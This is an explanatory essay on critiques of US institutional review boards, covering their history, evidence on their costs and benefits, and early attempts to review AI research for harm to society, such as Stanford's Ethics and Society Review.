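# Critiques of institutional review boards and what they imply for overseeing AI research

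## How review boards work and how they came to govern social science

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Many countries call it a research ethics committee. American boards draw most of their authority from the Common Rule, a regulation first published in 1991. It governs human-subjects research supported by federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

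Physicians, lawyers and historians have attacked review boards for delaying valuable work, contradicting one another and spreading beyond the medical experiments that prompted them. The last criticism matters most to anyone who wants similar committees to oversee AI research, since that would extend this kind of review to another field. The best-documented extension so far is into social science.

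### What a board does

*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the current text of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule, requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, at least one must not be, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The board may call in outside experts on an unfamiliar subject, but they cannot vote.

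The rule requires approval for research that involves human subjects, and it defines both terms. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or specimens through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or specimens the researcher uses. Because subjects must be living, a historian reading the letters of the dead has none. A data analyst who uses identifiable private records may have thousands without meeting any of them.

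Such projects take one of three routes:

- **Exempt** research fits a listed low-risk category, such as an anonymous survey of adults, and escapes most of the rule's requirements. The word does not carry its everyday meaning. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, according to UAMS's *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, an exempt study still gets some board oversight.
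- **Expedited** review is for work that appears on a government list and poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The chair or an experienced member handles it and may approve it or ask for changes, but may not reject it.
- **Full-board** review takes in everything else. A majority of members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote yes.

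To approve a study, board members must find that the researcher has minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that subjects are selected fairly, and that they will give informed consent, normally in writing. Members also consider privacy and the monitoring of safety data where these apply, but not the long-range effects of applying the findings. A board can waive consent for minimal-risk research that could not practicably be done without the waiver, provided the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare. If the board refuses a study, no university official may approve it.

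These criteria rest on three principles in the Belmont Report, which a federal commission completed in 1978. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, so researchers must obtain consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the most benefit, which requires weighing risks. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, so subjects must be selected fairly.

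### From medical scandals to interviews

Abuses in medical research led Congress to create the commission. In the 1960s the physician Henry Beecher documented dozens of unethical medical studies. In the early 1970s the public learned of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors had left Black men untreated to watch the disease progress. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up the commission and required funded institutions to have boards review "biomedical and behavioral research". Neither Congress nor the commission defined "behavioral research". The historian Zachary Schrag, interviewed for IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017), blamed that omission for decades of confusion about the law's scope.

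Schrag, of George Mason University, reconstructed what happened next in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010). He worked mainly from the files of the director's office at the National Institutes of Health, the commission's records, and the papers of Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who campaigned against the rules. He also interviewed participants. In a conversation with the American Historical Association, Schrag (2011) said he had expected to find that boards began interfering with social science only in the 1990s, through a new reading of old rules. He found that officials had discussed social science since the mid-1960s and had deliberately brought it under the boards by the late 1970s. It counts in his favor that he changed his view because of the evidence, but he was never neutral, since he had worked on behalf of oral historians since 2004.

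Federal health officials and the commission's members made those decisions. Schrag describes them as physicians, psychologists and ethicists ignorant of social science. Some of the regulators themselves believed that Congress had not given the department the power to impose review on social science. Ellen Marakowitz, an anthropologist on Columbia University's board, reviewed the book for the American Association of University Professors. In her review, *Regulated Research*, she notes that the commission had no representatives from the social sciences, yet its work led to a definition of human-subjects research that included all surveys, all fieldwork and "even conversations".

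Advocates of review had little evidence of harm by social scientists. They pointed to Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970), a study of sex between men in public lavatories. Humphreys posed as a participant, noted license plates and used them to identify the men. Exposure could have ruined them. Schrag replies that such covert work is rare and that a committee won't necessarily have better moral judgment than the researcher. *Tearoom Trade* does show that a social scientist can endanger people without touching them, but it is a single case, whereas Beecher had shown a pattern in medicine.

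The commission was also more cautious than later users of its report. In a footnote to the Belmont Report, it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and it left the matter to a successor body. Schrag consulted the report after he was taught in his university's compulsory training course that its principles underlie "all human subject research". The footnote mentions experiments and not interviews, so it does not by itself put oral history outside the report, but it does show that the commission did not think it had dealt with all research on people.

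Hundreds of scholars protested between 1977 and 1980, and Pool pressed for broad exemptions for research that normally carries little or no risk. In 1980 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have restricted the regulations somewhat, Schrag told Washington Monthly, but it died in the Senate. The 1981 regulations exempted only some survey research and interviews with public officials. But review later spread to projects with no federal funding, and after harsh enforcement actions in the 1990s, universities tightened their control over every discipline. When Schrag asked Columbia to renew its approval for his own dissertation interviews, he had to take medical-ethics training and fill in irrelevant forms.

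This is usually called mission creep, the spread of review to research and concerns it was not set up to cover. In *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects* (2005), generally known as the Illinois White Paper, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois attributed it to incentives more than ambition. The system rewards boards for procedure and documentation over attention to difficult ethical questions. Unclear definitions leave responsibilities unclear, and universities apply federal requirements to work that is not federally funded. Administrators also take exaggerated precautions against lawsuits and against a federal shutdown of their research programs. Schrag similarly found that the system heavily penalizes people who err by letting research proceed and rarely questions a decision to restrict it. If these incentives are the cause, board members' goodwill will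 not stop mission creep.

### Schrag's case against review

A year after the book, Schrag (2011) published a short polemic, *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*. It sorted the complaints he had been collecting on a blog since December 2006, about one a week, into six arguments.

Schrag starts with restrictions that make no sense for the work in question. Irena Grugulis, who was studying how people at a computer games company learned their skills, reported that her ethics committee demanded written consent from about 250 office workers, every delivery person, and the baristas and waitresses who served her and her informants. The committee gave way after a long correspondence. Scott Atran, an anthropologist, wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to understand what leads people into terrorism. His board blocked the research, arguing that prisoners cannot freely consent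 and that the interviews might expose terrorists still at large to arrest. Public health researchers complained that they could not get permission to buy single cigarettes to find out which shops were selling them illegally. Schrag argues that boards carry over the rules for drug trials, reasoning that if injecting a person requires consent, perhaps watching one does too. He adds that boards disagree widely about identical proposals, a claim that others have since tested.

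He next argues that review of social science is "a solution in search of a problem". He writes that crediting boards with the scarcity of harm is like crediting a tiger-repellent rock with the absence of tigers from an American town. He concedes that social scientists sometimes hurt people. Nancy Scheper-Hughes's book on an Irish village remarked on "incestual preoccupations" among brothers and sisters who shared a house, and the villagers were still angry twenty years later. Sudhir Venkatesh, studying the underground economy of a Chicago housing project, showed some of his notes to two powerful residents, who used them to extort money from their neighbors. The first harm came from publication and the second from a careless act in the field, neither of which a consent form covers.

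Schrag contrasts such cases with the testimony of Stuart Plattner, who handled human-subjects questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006 and "never learned of one case" of actual harm to a respondent in anthropological research. Plattner was well placed to hear about disputes between boards and researchers, but less so to hear from respondents, since a villager injured by an anthropologist has no obvious way to tell a funding agency in Washington. He also remembered a proposal for fieldwork in a part of Mexico recently torn by violence, whose author did not understand the danger to the people interviewed. Plattner knew of that danger because the researcher had to submit the plan in advance, which supports some kind of prior review, though not necessarily by an IRB.

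The third complaint is that boards lack relevant expertise. The chair of the board that stopped Atran specialized in how window tinting and defrosters affect drivers' vision. Boards routinely make researchers warn participants that sensitive questions may distress them, but one study of questions about topics such as illegal drug use found that few participants felt threatened or embarrassed. Schrag also cites the sociologist Laura Stark, who sat in on three university boards and saw all three judge proposals partly by their spelling and typing errors. Her direct observation is better evidence than an aggrieved applicant's story, though three boards are a small sample.

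Fourth, Schrag argues that boards apply the wrong ethics, because a doctor should not harm a patient, but a researcher who studies powerful people may rightly harm them by exposing what they do. Huw Beynon saw managers at a Ford factory tell men to keep working beside a colleague's corpse, and reporting this was bound to hurt the company. Rules meant to protect a group can also silence people inside it. Under Canada's 1998 policy, researchers needed a band council's approval to interview Aboriginal people, so dissidents needed permission to talk from the council they opposed. Even the consent form can do harm, as in Marakowitz's example of a husband who learns from the paperwork that his wife took part in research on domestic abuse.

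Schrag's fifth argument is that review harms other people too. Students on short schedules drop projects. Community members who worked as full collaborators lose credit when a board insists on anonymity. Jerry Menikoff, then director of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule for HHS, said that time spent on one protocol is taken from others, so attention to low-risk interviews can leave subjects of riskier studies less protected. Schrag also asks whether more interviews by Atran might have averted a bombing, though this is conjecture.

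Lastly, Schrag argues that better options exist. Some would keep a committee but change what it does. It could ask four open-ended questions about the project and its ethical problems, exempt work that follows an agreed template, or hand review to people in the same discipline. Others would drop prior review. An outside reader could check a manuscript before publication for passages that might harm an identifiable person, which would at least have given Scheper-Hughes a warning. Legislators could shield research notes from subpoena. People who feel wronged could complain or sue, as they do over other misconduct, though Schrag admits that many lack the means.

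Schrag closes by arguing that the defenders of review bear the burden of proof, and in his view they can point to few successes. He describes one, in which Johns Hopkins suspended Gilbert Burnham from leading human-subjects research because the forms in his survey of deaths in Iraq had space for names he had promised not to collect. That was health research, and Schrag could think of no comparable case outside that field.

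### How much the evidence can bear

Archives are good evidence of how a rule arose because they can show who took part, what the officials had read and which objections they set aside. Nobody in this dispute has seriously challenged Schrag on those points. Testimony can establish that review deters some research. Atran's project did not go ahead as he planned it, and Schrag told Washington Monthly that graduate students and untenured faculty are extremely vulnerable to threats and that people avoid certain topics, above all sexuality.

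Neither kind of evidence gives a rate. The horror stories are published because they are extreme. Most are told by the researcher, and outsiders can seldom check the other side because boards keep their reasoning largely to themselves. Nobody keeps a record of studies that were never proposed. Schrag admits in the book that "we cannot measure the research lost to ethics review", and then says it is clear that society has fewer books and articles as a result. Some loss is plausible, but it could be anywhere from minor to serious. The closest his article comes to a number is L. L. Wynn's survey of ethnographers, in which 8 percent thought the changes their committees recommended would protect informants and 32 percent thought them detrimental to participants. The survey collected researchers' opinions of changes they had to make to their studies and didn't count the studies lost.

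Marakowitz accepts most of Schrag's history but disputes his conclusion. She thinks he gives too little credence to the risks of social research. For example, he calls the government subpoena the most serious threat to confidentiality but does not mention that boards can require certificates of confidentiality, which keep prosecutors from obtaining sensitive data. Several of her students who had resented review later told her that it had made them think about risks to the people they studied. This is a board member's account of her own students, so it calls for the same caution as the horror stories, but it does suggest that a flexible board can do some good.

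Other countries have tried to design ethics review to suit social science. Canada gave its social science funding council a share in writing the national policy, and the 2010 edition has a chapter on how qualitative research differs from biomedicine. Schrag thought Canada's system was imperfect but easily more promising than the American one. Finland's national advisory board concluded that a social science project needs review only if it has one of six listed features, such as an intervention in subjects' physical integrity.

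Rebecca Tapscott, a social scientist who studies ethics review as a form of regulation, argued in 2025 that reform is misguided for social and political science. The editors' introduction to Tapscott's *From Inside Ethics Review Boards* (2026) gives the core of her view, which is that review moved from biomedicine into the social sciences mostly unchanged and may be unable even to recognize the harms it does there. Morshed Mannan, who directs research ethics at Edinburgh Law School and writes alongside her, gives the example of a signed consent form, which can put a Rohingya refugee at risk. A reformer would answer that a board can waive the signature, as American boards already may, but the board must first recognize the danger, and Tapscott doubts that it can. She is concerned with social and political research, whereas the law professor Carl Schneider would abolish the boards for medicine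 as well.

### The revised rule and the next revision

American regulators trimmed the rules in a 2017 revision, often called the 2018 Common Rule, which took general effect in January 2019. The revised rule no longer defines oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship as research when they focus on the specific individuals they describe. It widened the exemption for surveys and interviews, so that sensitive and identifiable answers can qualify once a board has checked the privacy safeguards. It also added an exemption for brief, harmless behavioral experiments on consenting adults and ended yearly renewal for most minimal-risk studies.

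In July 2017 Schrag judged that this helped the scholars who were now outside the rule but did little for those still inside it. The department had dropped a 2011 proposal to make every institution provide an appeal, and boards still had no duty to base decisions on empirical evidence or to share what they knew with one another. He wanted researchers to decide for themselves whether their projects were exempt, as he says they did in the 1980s. But a board official named Stockdale, quoted in *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions* while the revision was still pending, said that most of the research passing through his office was exempt and that handling it built a collaborative relationship in which researchers came back with questions. The benefit may be real, but an office that handles mostly exempt studies would have reason to claim it either way.

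HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is "considering revising" the Common Rule again, for example by clarifying terminology, adding exemptions for certain low-risk research and making trivial changes to a protocol easier to handle. The government's regulatory agenda, posted in July 2026, lists the project at the proposed-rule stage, according to the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026). *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) objects that the department also means to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure from which boards must protect prisoners, children and poor people.

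Nobody outside the government can yet judge who is right, because the department appears to have published no proposed text as of early December 2026. A significant rule would normally appear before publication on the White House's list of regulatory actions awaiting review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, but the revision was not among the list's 173 entries in late October.

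## What is known about the costs and benefits of review boards

Carl Schneider, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that review boards do more harm than good. He judges them as a lawyer would judge any regulator and told Inside Higher Ed that the system is "virtually a model of how to regulate badly".

Schneider argues that boards answer to nobody and that their jurisdiction has no clear limits. He says they work from principles so vague that they give almost no guidance, where a good regulator would have rules. He also objects that boards can ignore ordinary fair procedure and need not explain their decisions, that their members cannot be expert in every field they review, and that they review more than they can handle. The charge about explanations is slightly overstated, since the Common Rule requires a board that rejects a study to give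 the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. But boards seldom have to reject a study because they can demand changes instead, and the rule does not require reasons for those.

Schneider would drop prior approval and instead punish researchers who do wrong, the way the law already treats doctors and journalists. He points out that doctors use unproven treatments every day without a committee approving each one. The comparison works well for interviews and record studies, whose risks people routinely handle without supervision, but less well for the first human test of a drug. A penalty can't undo a subject's death, and the subject takes the risk largely for other people's benefit, whereas a doctor's treatment is meant to help the patient.

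George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, found Schneider's book "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". In *Research Censorship on Campus*, he agrees that boards should stop reviewing any surveys or interviews of adults, and he would also end their authority over stored tissue and medical records. He doubts that boards are government regulators, since universities appoint the members, and he blames university managers for turning them into compliance offices. He would make OHRP an independent agency that reviews the most dangerous studies itself, hears appeals from local boards and publishes its opinions, so that precedents build up. He would also cut consent forms to a page, give members of the public a majority on each board and open the meetings. Most of these changes address Schneider's complaints about procedure but keep prior approval. Whether prior approval is worth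 keeping depends on the boards' costs and the harm they prevent, and researchers have measured the costs far better than the benefits.

### Disagreement between boards

The cleanest way to test whether boards are consistent is to send the same protocol to many of them. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one hospital quality-improvement study through review by 14 boards. Twelve boards used expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Local conditions might explain some of this variation, but it is hard to see why the same low-risk study should need a consent form at one hospital and not at another.

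The boards decided quickly, in 14 days on average, but the investigators at each site had already taken 45 days to submit. Patel and colleagues attribute that delay partly to unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules. Figures on how fast boards decide don't include the time before submission.

Speed also varies between committees. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covers 807 protocols and 15 committees. The three slowest committees took a median of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other twelve. The committees handled different protocols, so the slow ones may have had harder cases.

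*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases, but in half of the reviews they never compared the risks of the proposed research with its benefits, which is the central judgment the Common Rule requires of them. Some members may have done this before the meeting, but the result still fits the complaint that boards attend to paperwork first.

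### Money, time and abandoned studies

The most widely read summary of the costs is Scott Alexander's review of Simon Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander is a psychiatrist, and Whitney is a physician and lawyer who served for two years on Stanford's board. According to the review, running the country's boards costs about $100 million a year, and delay and compliance cost another $1.5 billion. Schneider adds that dealing with boards can take up 15 percent of a multi-site study's budget. That figure comes from researchers' reports of their own experience and is better read as a bad case than as an average.

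In New South Wales, applications in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review. The committees had them for 45 of those days and the researchers, presumably making changes, had them for the other 32.

Alexander also describes a study that was abandoned because of the review process. His hospital screened patients for bipolar disorder with a short questionnaire, and he wanted to record how often its result matched the doctors' later diagnosis. Patients would have been treated as before. The board wanted consent forms signed in pen, on a ward that allowed patients only pencils. After months of this it asked for 27 changes, and the four doctors working on the study gave up. This is an annoyed applicant's side of the story, but it is a first-hand account of a specific loss. As far as he knows, the hospital still uses the questionnaire without knowing whether it works.

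### The Michigan checklist

The best-known case against review boards concerns Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care physician at Johns Hopkins. He worked with Michigan hospitals to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, using a checklist of simple precautions that nurses reminded doctors to follow. More than 100 intensive-care units took part. American Medical News (2008) reported that the median rate among these units dropped to zero, while rates nationally ran as high as 5.2 infections for every 1,000 days of catheter use.

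According to Alexander, OHRP read about the checklist study in *The New Yorker*, halted it midway and said it could not restart without consent from every patient, doctor and nurse. Atul Gawande, who wrote *The Checklist Manifesto*, then shamed the agency into relenting. The experiment resumed and found that the checklist had saved about 1,500 lives. Nobody knows how many people died because of the six-month delay.

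The documents show a different sequence of events. The hospitals ran the interventions between March 2004 and September 2005, and Pronovost's team published the results in December 2006. A reader of that article then complained to OHRP, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. Hopkins was already answering the allegations in March 2007, months before the *New Yorker* piece that December and more than two years before Gawande's book.

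In July OHRP (2007) ruled that Hopkins's board had been wrong to call the study exempt. The board had used an exemption for research on existing data, but the data did not yet exist when Pronovost applied, and the team was testing an intervention. OHRP counted both the patients and the staff as subjects, so the consent rules applied to both. OHRP's letter of November 2007 records that Hopkins itself had told Pronovost to suspend the project until its board approved it, and that he had stopped collecting data. Gawande attacked OHRP in *The New York Times* on December 30. Hopkins's board approved the project on January 4. In February OHRP (2008) closed the case, adding that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

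So the dispute cannot have delayed the discovery, which had already been published. It interrupted follow-up data collection for some months. By January 2008 Michigan hospitals were using the checklist as ordinary care, though OHRP's letters don't show whether any unit had stopped using it the previous autumn. The publicity may have slowed adoption elsewhere, but nobody has measured that, so there is no basis for estimating how many deaths the dispute caused.

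OHRP still handled this badly. It took seven months to mention that a lighter form of review had been available. Pronovost said, in *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, that applying for expedited review would have been "a trivial difference in work". One complaint about a study that had already succeeded also led to more review of projects nobody had complained about. Hopkins had meanwhile begun searching its other federally funded quality-improvement proposals for any that had skipped review, and said it would not accept applications to exempt them.

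### ISIS-2 and the deaths-from-delay sum

The second famous case holds up better. ISIS-2, a trial run in 16 countries during the 1980s, tested aspirin and streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, in people having heart attacks. British doctors could ask for consent however they thought sensible. In the United States, Alexander writes, Harvard's board required a four-page form that listed risks such as the taste of the aspirin, and patients had to sign that they had read and understood it while they were having a heart attack. Doctors who gave or withheld the same drugs outside the trial did not need a form.

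Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Relative to population, that makes the American rate about a sixtieth of the British one, though Alexander puts it at a hundredth. The combination cut deaths from heart attack by roughly two fifths, so each month of delay in getting the result mattered.

Whitney and Schneider worked out how much it mattered. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their sum:

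deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in death rate × rise in uptake × months of delay

19,633 × 0.056 × 0.75 × 8 ≈ 6,597

The calculation starts with the number of Americans hospitalized with heart attacks each month who could have taken the drugs. It then applies the fall in the death rate, which was 56 fewer deaths for every thousand patients treated. Uptake rose from almost nothing before the trial to about three quarters of eligible patients ten years later. The calculation uses the later figure because a late result delays the whole course of adoption, so the patients who lose out are those who would eventually have received the drugs. The published answer was 6,538, and the gap between that and the result calculated here would disappear if the fall in the death rate was 5.55 percentage points before rounding.

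The least certain input is the eight-month delay, which is how much sooner the trial would have filled if the United States had enrolled as many patients as Britain. Rory Collins, one of the principal investigators, assumed six months. Matching Britain's enrollment rate per head of population would have saved 20 months, which raises the estimated death toll to about 16,500. Alexander reports a six-month delay and about 6,000 deaths, but at 75 percent uptake, a six-month delay gives about 4,900 deaths. Reaching 6,000 would require nearly every eligible patient to have received the drugs.

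The answer also depends on how much of the delay the board caused. With the delay fixed at eight months, the sum gives:

| Rise in uptake | Board caused all of the delay | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6,600 | 3,300 | 660 |
| 50% | 4,400 | 2,200 | 440 |
| 25% | 2,200 | 1,100 | 220 |

Hunter argues that researchers ought to obtain informed consent whether or not a committee makes them, so the time it takes should be attributed to ethics rather than regulation. That is a fair point, but the duty to obtain consent does not require a four-page form in an emergency, and the form may not even have informed anyone. Alexander cites an experiment by Lasagna and Epstein in which people given a short form scored twice as well on a comprehension test as people given a long one. Some of the delay came from asking for consent at all and some from using that form, but nobody has measured how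 much each contributed.

Hunter also objects to counting by single trials. He argues that most trials do not find a treatment that saves lives, so delaying them causes no deaths, and that researchers waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research hardly falls. His first point is right, and Whitney and Schneider also treat ISIS-2 as unusual. His second point misses part of the harm. If every trial in a field reports two months late, the field does as much work as before, but each year's patients are treated using knowledge that is two months older. Hunter's own conversion shows that this can matter. With New South Wales's 77 days of review, the ISIS-2 calculation gives 2,087 lives lost, not counting any effect of consent forms.

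Estimates for a whole country are much weaker. Australian oncologists estimated that about 60 Australians a year die because of delays in reviewing cancer trials. They took the yearly improvement in cancer survival, about 360 lives, and attributed the loss of two months' worth to review. This assumes that all of the improvement comes from research that waits for Australian committees. Alexander guesses, with low confidence, that delays "probably" kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. For that to be true, boards would have to delay between one and a half and fifteen trials as important as ISIS-2 every year, and be responsible for the whole delay each time. The Australian method, scaled up to the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer each year, gives about 1,000 deaths a year. Review very probably causes some deaths, but the evidence does not support an estimate of tens of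 thousands a year.

### What boards prevent

There is almost no data on the benefits of review boards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for an accepted measure of how well boards protect people. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) cites four literature reviews, including a 2011 one by Abbott and Grady, and none found a validated measure. OHRP and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither has assessed whether following them protects people, although official bodies have recommended such assessments since 1998. The health department agreed to convene experts on the question.

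Most academic research on ethics review has not examined its costs and benefits. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), by Nicholls and colleagues, found 198 papers on the quality of ethics review. Three quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

According to Alexander, Whitney looked for people who had died unexpectedly from research and found five in 25 years, with no good evidence that such deaths were more common before enforcement tightened in the late 1990s. Alexander concludes that boards save "a tiny handful" of people a year. But those five died despite review, and no count includes the people a board saved by insisting on a lower dose or a safety monitor, or the subjects who were injured or deceived and survived.

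Audits of the boards are not reassuring. In 2009, GAO reported that its investigators had made up a medical device and sent a protocol for testing it to three commercial boards, one of which approved the protocol.

A board can approve a study without seeing the dangers in how researchers will carry it out. Dan Markingson, a young man with psychosis, killed himself in 2004 while taking part in a University of Minnesota trial of antipsychotic drugs that the university's board had approved. He had enrolled while under a court order that let him avoid commitment only if he followed his treatment plan, so he probably did not feel free to refuse. His mother repeatedly warned the researchers that he was getting worse. In 2015 Minnesota's legislative auditor found serious ethical problems and conflicts of interest in the case. A single suicide cannot establish that the trial caused it, but the dangers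 lay in how the researchers recruited Markingson and whether they listened to his mother, and a committee could not have seen either by reading a protocol in advance. Schneider can cite the case as proof that boards fail at their own job. It equally supports closer supervision of studies once they are running, and it is difficult to reconcile with relying on punishment instead, since the auditor's findings came eleven years after Markingson's death.

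### Why boards lean toward refusal

Schneider, Whitney and Alexander all attribute boards' caution to how blame is assigned. If someone dies in a study that a board approved, the victim can be identified, and lawsuits, headlines and federal sanctions may follow. People who die because a board delayed a treatment never learn of the delay, and nobody can sue on their behalf. A board member who cares only about avoiding blame will therefore demand another safeguard even when the deaths it is expected to cause outweigh its benefit. Whitney attacks the system but mostly defends the people on the boards, because members need not be foolish or unkind to act this way.

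Alexander traces this fear to a real federal crackdown on research, but he is wrong about what triggered it. In his account, a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 1998, and the official Gary Ellis then closed down research there and at a dozen or so other institutions. The person who died was Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, and she died in 2001, after OHRP had replaced Ellis's office. Federal officials had already suspended research at other universities in the late 1990s. Northwestern University's review staff grew from two people to 45 between the late 1990s and 2007.

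Review boards' fear of federal penalties now exceeds the actual risk. GAO found that OHRP inspects less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees each year, and that none of the violations OHRP found between 2010 and 2021 led it to restrict a board or an institution. The FDA restricted eight boards in that period. Universities still face lawsuits and bad publicity, and these figures may not reassure one that remembers a shutdown. But the pattern suggests that lighter enforcement alone will not make boards less cautious. Refusals would also need to have consequences for boards, such as through the published appeals that Annas proposes.

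### One board per study

Regulators are pursuing a narrower reform, in which a single board reviews a study for all the sites where it runs. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) made the case for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoting government inspectors who thought that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The National Institutes of Health adopted the policy in 2016, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required it for most federally funded multi-institution studies.

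Privately funded drug trials are the main gap. In September 2022, the FDA proposed a similar rule for the research it regulates, but it had not finished the rule by June 2026. That month, the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a program to speed up American clinical trials. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FDA plans to continue the rulemaking as part of the program, most of which consists of nonbinding proposals, draft guidance and pilots.

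Patel and colleagues followed a study that went through 14 reviews and was given contradictory consent rules. A single board would have eliminated most of the reviews and all of the contradictions. Hunter, who rejects the death tolls, also wants to end duplicate reviews. The savings will be smaller than they look, because each site still has to sign an agreement with the reviewing board and settle who checks state law and local conditions.

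Single review also makes a study more dependent on the judgment of one committee, which is often commercial. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, handled 25 percent of the investigational drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Meanwhile, mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. Some of the experts GAO interviewed think a way to measure boards' effectiveness is now more urgent, because a hospital must rely on an outside board whose quality it cannot assess.

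## Attempts to review AI research for harm to society

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, boards weighing a study's risks should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives the effect of research on public policy as an example. Harm from the later use of results is known as downstream risk, and it is most of what people fear from AI research. A board that follows the rule can check how researchers obtained and stored the photographs for a facial-recognition study, but it should not count what the police might later do with the software.

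### The long-range-effects clause

The clause's example suggests an unstated reason for it. A committee that could consider effects on public policy could block a study of welfare or policing because its members disliked the laws the findings might support. In 2022 Elisa Hurley discussed the clause in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, a two-part essay published by PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research ethics. She was then its executive director. In the second part, she suggests that the research system has tolerated downstream risk in the name of academic freedom, and on the assumption that peer review would weed out bad science.

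This clause doesn't apply to most AI research, because the research either has no human subjects as the rule defines them or is exempt. Developers train models on huge collections of public posts, purchase histories and medical records stripped of names. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, add that boards such as Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as research about the algorithm rather than about a person, so the rule doesn't cover it.

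SACHRP, a federal committee that advises the health secretary on protecting research subjects, took a broader view of what the rule covers. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) held that building an AI tool for use beyond the original dataset is research and should get the same oversight as developing a diagnostic test. The committee also said boards should not have to ask whether a scraped photograph is "about" the person in it.

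SACHRP concluded that existing exemptions cover much AI research. Boards would probably class the rest as minimal risk, send it through expedited review and waive consent. Most boards would also read the long-range-effects clause as stopping them from protecting groups against profiling or entrenched bias. SACHRP pointed out that the rule lets a board count benefits to society in a study's favor but not harms to society against it.

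Hurley's main example of what this leaves out is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it was racially biased. Its designers had used past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less had been spent on them, so the algorithm rated them as less needy than they were. Better consent forms or stricter privacy rules for the people in the training data would not have fixed this; someone had to examine how the tool would affect the patients it was used on.

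### Whether to remove the clause

Hurley asks whether regulators should delete the clause or whether separate bodies should review AI research for its effects on society, but she doesn't choose between them. One comment under her essay argues that boards can already count downstream harm, because the rule requires them to weigh the importance of the knowledge a study will produce and, in the commenter's view, that importance can be negative. Under that reading, the clause would have almost no effect. The comments also contain a good argument for keeping the clause: some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful, as had become clear at a PRIM&R meeting.

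SACHRP recommended formal guidance rather than removal of the clause. The guidance would have the health department consider likely benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. SACHRP thought many of these harms reach well beyond any single institution, and that leaving them to individual institutions would produce inconsistent protections. That fear is reasonable given how differently boards already treat identical protocols.

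Schrag's history of mission creep is a strong reason to be cautious about deleting the rule that stops boards from counting long-range effects. Boards would still have the incentives that led them to restrict research, and almost any finding can be misused by somebody.

Deletion would also affect the wrong research. It would apply to every study that boards already review, including surveys and interviews on political subjects, but most AI research would remain exempt from review because the definition of a human subject would not change. A board could then reject a sociologist's interviews with gun owners because of their possible political effects, but still could not review a facial-recognition system trained on public photographs. To cover AI research, regulators would have to widen the definition too, a far larger expansion than the one Schrag describes.

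### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford worked around the Common Rule by making review a condition of funding. Since 2020, researchers who win certain internal grants have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before the university releases the money. The ESR is the closest thing to a field trial of reviewing AI research for harm to society.

Applicants submit a short statement with their grant proposal, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explaining how the research design will reduce them. The organizers added the requirement for this explanation after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The funding program first judges the proposals on merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each one, one from the project's broad field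 and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.

The panel then either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the funding program makes the final decision.

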